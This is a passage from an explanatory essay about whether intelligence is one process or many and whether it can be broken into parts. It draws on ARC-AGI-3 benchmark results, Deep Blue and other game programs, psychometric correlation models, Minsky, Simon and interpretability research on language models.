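| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. More reasoning usually lowered the total cost, because Astra then finished the games in fewer actions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

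OpenAI had complained about the test conditions in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. Allowing this seems reasonable when comparing a model with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. A single standard harness is still useful for comparing models with one another.

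A harness can also contain much human guidance. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened and use it to plan. They report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the ordinary test. ARC Prize has not verified their result, and they reran games with low scores and kept the better attempt. But they used existing models with unchanged weights, so much of the improvement must have come from the procedure people designed around the models, as well as from the extra attempts.

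Astra's results are good evidence that it can learn certain new tasks in very few actions. They are weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the score doesn't account for the vast amount of text and practice used to train the model. But people also come to the games with years of experience and evolved abilities.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats the cost of solving a task as part of the measure of intelligence, and by that standard a bill of $17,000 or more also matters. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Even a score of 99.9% on a collection of small puzzle games can't establish that a system has that ability.

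### Capable, intelligent, conscious

Some of the disagreement about these machines disappears if we ask separately whether a system is capable, intelligent or conscious. Capability means getting good results on a particular task under known conditions. Deep Blue was extremely capable at chess, and the table of 10^62 entries would be too. Searle and Kasparov accepted that Deep Blue won, so its victory could not settle their dispute with McDermott.

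Whether Deep Blue was intelligent depends partly on what the word means. Kasparov, who compared it to an alarm clock, and McDermott, who called it a "little bit" intelligent, both thought it was very narrow. They differed mainly over how much credit to give for competence in one subject. Searle's disagreement with McDermott is more fundamental. In Searle's literal sense of the word, only something with a mental life can be intelligent, so no amount of learning or generality would be enough. McDermott thought researchers could explain a great deal about thinking before they had to explain awareness.

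Time's *How Hard Is Chess* conflates consciousness with intelligence when it says that Deep Blue has no more of a mind than a flowerpot. Deep Blue may well be no more conscious than a flowerpot, but the comparison is misleading about intelligence in Chollet's or McDermott's sense, because a flowerpot can't solve any problems.

High scores in chess or ARC-AGI-3 are poor evidence of consciousness, because they measure what a system achieves, not whether it experiences anything. Searle compared a computer simulation of the brain to a simulation of the stomach, which would not digest a pizza however accurate it was. He admitted he could not prove that a computer isn't conscious, just as he could not prove that his chair isn't, but he saw no reason to think faster computation would make a computer conscious.

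He also pointed out that anyone can program a computer to print "I am conscious". Language models make this problem harder. They learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model could describe an inner life convincingly whether or not it had one. Developers can also train a model to deny having an inner life, and that denial would be no more reliable.

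## Whether intelligence must be one process that can be taken apart

Block thought that a system's internal processing determines whether it is intelligent, but he left open what that processing has to be. Many researchers have hoped that two claims about it are true. The first, singleness, is that the same process is at work whenever a system behaves intelligently, whether it is playing chess, writing a letter or planning a journey. The second, decomposability, is that whatever produces intelligent behaviour divides into parts that people can understand one at a time.

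Being a single process and being separable into parts are different properties, and a system can have either without the other. A soap film on a wire frame of any shape settles into a surface whose area no small change could reduce. It does this by the same process every time, but no part of the film has a separate job. A hospital laboratory has no single process, because it tests blood, urine and tissue by largely unrelated methods. Its work still divides easily into parts, and a technician can explain each method step by step.

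The claim that intelligence is one process can also be about how a system learns or about how it works once it has learned. Pupils may learn the piano and long division in the same way, by practising while a teacher corrects their mistakes, but playing the piano is a different process from doing long division. Evidence that a brain or a network learns everything in one way is therefore not evidence that it uses a single process for every task.

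### Early expectations about chess

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Bostrom quotes this in *Superintelligence* (2014) to show how highly researchers once regarded chess. He thinks the expectation was perhaps not unreasonable, because great chess seemed to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and maybe even a model of the opponent's thinking. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match 40 years later.

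In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed more specifically that no program that only played chess could ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, wrote after the 1996 match that events had thoroughly disproved this guess, although Deep Blue had just lost to Kasparov. He noted that the machine couldn't even answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But he thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, noticing where Deep Blue was weak and exploiting it. Davis expected this ability to matter even if a later machine won. One did in 1997, after its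 designers had done part of this work for it by studying its losses and changing its evaluation function.

Hofstadter kept his view of intelligence after changing his mind about chess. In 1996 he said he had realised that chess didn't require thought, but that music and literature still did. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes his later opinion that Deep Blue's success reveals nothing about how people play. Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, now takes a similar view of language. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says language models have proved that a system can master language before it reaches intelligence.

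Such retreats can be sensible, since people probably did overestimate what chess requires. However, if an ability stops counting as a sign of intelligence as soon as a special-purpose method can reproduce it, no machine can be evidence against the view that intelligence is one process. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, complained that people stop calling a method AI once it works. Those who hold the one-process view can avoid this problem by saying in advance which abilities need that process. Hofstadter did so in 1979, which is why a chess machine could prove him wrong.

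### Search as the common process

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, proposed that intelligent systems solve problems by searching. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores patterns, combines them into expressions, and can create, copy, change and delete those expressions. The patterns can stand for objects or for processes the machine can carry out. General-purpose computers are physical symbol systems, and Newell and Simon thought people were too. Their heuristic-search hypothesis is that such a system solves problems "by generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". The search has to be heuristic, meaning guided by rules of thumb, because no real system has time to try every possibility.

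Newell and Simon used algebra as an example. To solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, a program could try numbers for X and test each one. A better program compares the equation with the form of the answer, "X = a number", and removes the differences. It subtracts 2X from both sides to get 3X + 3 = 15, subtracts 3 to get 3X = 12, and divides by 3 to get X = 4. Newell and Simon counted both methods as search, although the better program never makes a wrong step. They concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence, because a system that knows enough goes straight to the goal and has to search widely only where its knowledge runs out.

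If search has to involve comparing options, the better program isn't searching, because it follows a policy that leads from each equation directly to the next. The broader definition, which counts any progressive modification of a symbol structure as search, makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less informative. It covers both a language model writing a proof one token at a time and a poet revising a line, without showing that they share a mechanism.

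Another of Newell and Simon's examples makes the hypothesis look even harder to refute. A chessboard has 64 squares, so 32 tiles can cover it if each tile covers two neighbouring squares. If someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners, 31 tiles cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Showing this by trying every arrangement would take far too long, but the colours of the squares prove it. The missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every tile covers one of each. Newell and Simon suggested that finding this argument might still be search, through ways of describing the problem instead of arrangements of tiles. They admitted that researchers knew very little about how such a search would work.

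In the narrower sense of comparing options, the evidence is mixed. Deep Blue supports the hypothesis, but Leela's policy plays strong chess in a single forward pass. Its network does some look-ahead internally, though.

Newell and Simon did not think search was the essence of intelligence. They wrote that there is no "intelligence principle", just as no vital principle makes things alive. They estimated that master-level chess takes roughly 50,000 stored patterns. On their view, a general method applies in every subject, but much of the skill in each comes from knowledge that is useless elsewhere.

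Newell still wanted a unified account of intelligence, but he seems to have accepted that it could be taken apart. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, trace his work from early search programs to unified theories of cognition and Soar, a system meant to handle many kinds of task with one fixed set of mechanisms. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, lists several functions that any broad enough intellectual task requires, including representation, problem solving, recognition and knowledge acquisition. These positions are consistent because one design can serve every task and still have several parts.

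Zenil proposes compression, together with prediction, as the common process. An astronomer who finds a law of planetary motion can replace a long table of positions with a short formula, which also gives future positions. Zenil regards the history of science as a history of such compressions. But a system can predict well without having found the short formula, as Vafa and colleagues' experiment with planetary orbits illustrates.

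### One kind of cortex

In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has much the same basic circuit everywhere. On this view, one area handles sight and another sound mainly because they receive different signals. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues later tested the idea in newborn ferrets by redirecting signals from the eyes to the area that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual areas do, but they were arranged in a less orderly way.

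The experiment is good evidence that one piece of cortex can learn to do another's job. It doesn't show that the circuits are identical, and areas of cortex do differ in their cells and connections. Much of the brain isn't cortex at all. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains most of the brain's neurons and has a very different circuit. The patients who lost their language but could still reason and play chess show that areas with similar circuits can still end up doing separate work. Mountcastle's proposal is therefore better support for a single way of learning than for a single way of thinking.

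### Why correlated scores don't show a common mechanism

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Pothos and Widdows recount that Charles Spearman explained this in 1904 by proposing a general factor that affects all tests, alongside abilities specific to particular tasks. In 1938 Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven primary abilities, such as verbal fluency and perceptual speed. Later psychologists, including John Carroll, reconciled the two views by arranging the abilities in a hierarchy with general ability at the top.

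It is tempting to think of the general factor as a process in the brain that some people have more of. But the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any such process. Suppose the mind has 100 small skills that vary independently and equally between people. Each test draws on 60 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their levels in those 60. Any two tests then share about 36 skills, because 60% of 60 is 36. The correlation between the tests is the number of shared skills divided by the number in each test:

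36 / 60 = 0.6.

With ten such tests, a single statistical factor would account for 64% of the variation in scores. Yet probably no more than one of the 100 skills would be used in all ten tests, and no skill would affect another.

Thomson's model shows that the correlations are not enough to establish a common mechanism, but it doesn't rule one out. Good health or schooling could also produce the correlations by raising many separate skills at once. A process that everyone had to the same degree wouldn't affect the correlations, because they only reflect differences between people.

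Some psychologists have suggested that the common mechanism is processing speed or working memory capacity. Pothos and Widdows note that computers exceed people in both, but this didn't make Deep Blue good at anything except chess. They also report that the ability to solve unfamiliar problems declines with age, while knowledge-based abilities such as vocabulary improve. This is some evidence against a single process, although experience could add to people's vocabulary even as the process that learns it gets worse.

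Language models' benchmark scores are correlated too. In 2023 David Ilić reported a strong general factor in the scores of more than a thousand models, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found that three factors described a smaller group of models better than one did. An obvious common cause is that developers tend to give their best models more computation, more text and better later training together, and each of these can improve many separate mechanisms.

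The size of such a factor also depends on which systems and tests the sample includes. Adding Deep Blue and a pocket calculator would lower the correlations, because each does only one thing well. Zenil's team found that newer versions of some language models did worse than their predecessors on a test of abstraction and prediction. Zenil suspects that developers optimised the newer versions for the usual tests, which reward answers a clever person would give.

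People sometimes use these correlations to predict what future machines will do. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a post from an AI safety research institute, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks it not unreasonable to expect other kinds of reasoning to improve along with programming ability. This is plausible for models trained on many subjects together, but much less certain for a system trained mainly on programming. Queen's extra training in chess raised its rating far above Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its explanations of chess still received lower marks.

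### Many agents and narrow machines

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, thought intelligence came from a great variety of processes rather than from one principle. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as a large collection of agents, each too simple to be intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on others that choose a place, add blocks and decide when to stop, and it does little more than that. The agent that adds blocks depends on others to find a block, pick it up and put it on top. None of them has a concept of a tower. McDermott also doubted that there would be a general theory of intelligence.

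Minsky's book contains little experimental evidence, so it mainly shows that a mind could work this way. Game-playing machines provide firmer evidence that different skills can have different mechanisms. Bostrom lists programs that matched or surpassed the best human players at several games, often by quite different methods. The program that solved draughts combined alpha-beta search with a database of 39 trillion endgame positions. TD-Gammon used reinforcement learning to learn backgammon by playing against itself. At a 2012 tournament, the crossword program Dr. Fill completed the puzzle that people found hardest but failed on some that required spelling words backwards or writing answers diagonally.

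McCarthy drew a similar lesson from chess. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as writing that chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others". He thought chess programs had replaced understanding with computation, and that they could play at a human level with far less computation once researchers understood the human mechanisms. AlphaZero partly supports his view, since it beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, but it acquired its mechanisms through training rather than from researchers' study of people.

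Narrow machines can do a task without a general process, but this doesn't show that people do it that way. A calculator adds without anything like a human mind, but a person might still use the same process for adding as for everything else.

The idea that intelligence has one essential ingredient is still influential. According to an article in Transformer, researchers who doubt that larger language models will be enough tend to believe that evolution gave people something fundamental that training on text cannot reproduce. As evidence, the article compares its author, who passed a driving test in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes strange mistakes. The comparison is good evidence that people need less driving experience to learn to drive, but not that a single ingredient explains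 why. People begin driving lessons after years of seeing, moving and watching traffic, and several abilities probably help.

### Explaining an ability by simpler abilities

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins described how to explain a complex ability by breaking it into simpler ones and showing how they work together. An assembly line, for example, can make a complicated product because each worker can do a simple task and the tasks happen in the right order. Cummins thought such an explanation was more valuable when the simpler abilities were much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind, and when their organisation was complicated.

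Dennett gave a similar account in terms of homunculi, imaginary little people in the head. If someone explains sight by a homunculus who watches a screen, they still have to explain how it sees. But they can replace the homunculus with a committee of stupider ones, each with a smaller job, and then replace each of those the same way. The explanation succeeds when the remaining jobs are so simple that a machine can do them.

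Deep Blue fits this pattern well. Its process for choosing a move divides into generating moves, searching, and scoring positions. Scoring divides further into steps such as looking up a rook's value in a table, which requires no understanding of chess. Engineers can say what each part is for because someone built it for that purpose.

The parts of real systems are seldom completely separate. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the connections within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. The temperature evens out within each room in a few hours, but the rooms take days to affect one another. Someone studying one room over a few hours can therefore ignore the others.

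Deep Blue was nearly decomposable in this sense, but its parts still had to work together. The earlier Deep Thought 2 had made errors at the boundary between its software and hardware searches.

Simon also thought natural systems would tend to have separable parts, and explained why with a story about two watchmakers. Each watch has 1,000 pieces. One watchmaker has to put all the pieces together in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart if anyone interrupts him. The other builds stable units of ten pieces, combines ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% at each step, the first needs about 2.3 million steps per watch on average and the second fewer than 1,200. Simon's own rougher calculation gave an even larger difference. He concluded that complex systems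 evolve much faster when they have stable intermediate parts.

The argument applies less well to neural networks. Training changes all the weights in small steps, and an interruption doesn't undo the progress already made. A network therefore has less need for stable, separate units, although training may still produce them if they help.

### Named parts and learned parts

Newell and Simon wrote in 1975 that "neither machines nor programs are black boxes", because people have designed them and can look inside. This is only half true of a trained network. Anyone who has the weights can read them all, but no designer can say what they are for, even though the training rule that produced them is short.

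A network can be broken down completely into multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations that are each easy to understand. But a list of these operations explains very little, because nobody can follow how hundreds of billions of weights combine. An explanation of the kind Cummins described needs parts larger than single operations but smaller than the whole network, such as groups of operations with recognisable functions.

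Researchers have found some groups of this kind, including the internal board in Othello-GPT, the rhyme features in Claude and the arithmetic heuristics in Llama. But the boundaries between learned parts are often unclear. In the network trained on taxi routes, for example, the patterns for different intersections overlap. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave no satisfying explanation for most of the inputs they tried. The unexplained computation may have parts that nobody has found yet, or it may not divide into parts that people could understand.

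Whole AI systems are often easier to take apart than the networks inside them. Zenil says that the systems behind some recent mathematical proofs combine language models with programs that follow explicit rules. Researchers can remove a component from a system and measure the difference, as Bhaskar and colleagues did when they replaced Queen's chess network with a written description of the position.

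Some developers plan AI systems with separate parts from the start. According to Transformer, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants one part to learn to predict a simplified summary of what it observes, and another to act and learn from the consequences. Each part could then help train the other.

### What one counterexample can prove

A single exception is enough to disprove a claim that intelligence must work in a certain way. Hofstadter's guess implied that any program able to beat everyone at chess must have general intelligence. The guess was wrong, because Deep Blue beat the world champion and later programs far surpassed all human players, but none of these programs could do anything except play chess.

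The same machines don't disprove the claim that general intelligence must be a single process. Deep Blue combined search, an opening book and endgame tables, but it wasn't generally intelligent, so the claim doesn't apply to it. A counterexample would have to be a generally intelligent system that works by several processes.

Human intelligence may consist of several processes. People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and patients with brain damage can lose their language while keeping much of their reasoning. This is strong evidence against a process so unified that damage to any part of it weakens every ability. Someone who accepts Mountcastle's proposal could reply that language and reasoning use the same kind of circuit in different places. So whether people have one process or several depends partly on how detailed the description is.

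Language models raise the same difficulty. A model uses one loop and one set of weights for everything it writes, which looks like a single process. But inside the network, Claude used different features to choose a rhyme and to add two numbers. Researchers also disagree about whether current models are generally intelligent. Even if a model were generally intelligent and worked by one process, that would show only that one process can be enough, not that intelligence requires one.

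Disproving the claim that intelligence must be decomposable would be even harder. Someone would have to show that a generally intelligent system has no understandable parts, and failing to find any wouldn't prove that there are none.

### Bostrom's suggestion

Bostrom draws a more cautious conclusion from chess. Since a "surprisingly simple algorithm" was enough for expert play, he is tempted to speculate that one might also be enough for general reasoning, or for some key ability in programming. The best existing method may be complicated only because nobody has found a simpler one. For over a thousand years, astronomers made the Earth-centred model of the planets more accurate by adding more and more circles. Copernicus replaced it with a simpler theory, which became more accurate after Kepler improved it.

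He admits that problems are probably harder than they look more often than they are easier. Early AI programs illustrate this. With five axioms and one rule of inference, a program can find a five-line proof by checking all 3,125 possibilities. For a 50-line proof, it would have to check about 9 × 10^34.

Chess also supports the suggestion less than it seems to. Deep Blue as a whole was complicated, even though minimax is simple to describe. Astronomers could find a simple theory because the planets follow a simple law. Nim likewise has a formula for perfect play, but Shannon doubted that chess has one, and there is no particular reason to think that reasoning about every subject has one.

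A simple method for general reasoning already exists, if "simple" only means that its description is short. Bostrom describes an ideal agent that gives a probability to every way the world could be, with higher probabilities for simpler worlds. It rules out the worlds its observations contradict, then chooses the action with the best expected result. These instructions fit into a few lines, but no computer could carry them out. Even a world consisting of a single screen of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, each either on or off, would have 2^1,000,000 possible states (about 10^301,030), and the agent would have to consider all of them.

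Bostrom therefore describes AI as a search for shortcuts that come close enough to this ideal. But good shortcuts often depend on the subject. A rule for spotting a dangerous rook doesn't help diagnose an illness. If every subject needs its own shortcuts, a simple algorithm can't contain them all, but it might be able to learn them.

A simple learning rule is therefore the most plausible form of Bostrom's suggestion, and it also fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson. But such a rule may build a complicated mind. Evolution works by copying, variation and selection, yet it has produced brains that scientists are far from understanding. Next-token training is just as easy to describe, and it left Llama with a large collection of separate rules of thumb for arithmetic. Bostrom could then be right that a simple algorithm is enough to produce general reasoning, and Minsky could also be right that this reasoning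 would be made of many different parts.

Even then, the learning rule would not work alone. Bostrom notes that programs that imitate evolution usually wander aimlessly or get stuck unless people choose a good way to encode the possible solutions. Language models depend on an enormous amount of human-written text. Much of the finished system's complexity may come from that text, which a description of the learning rule leaves out.
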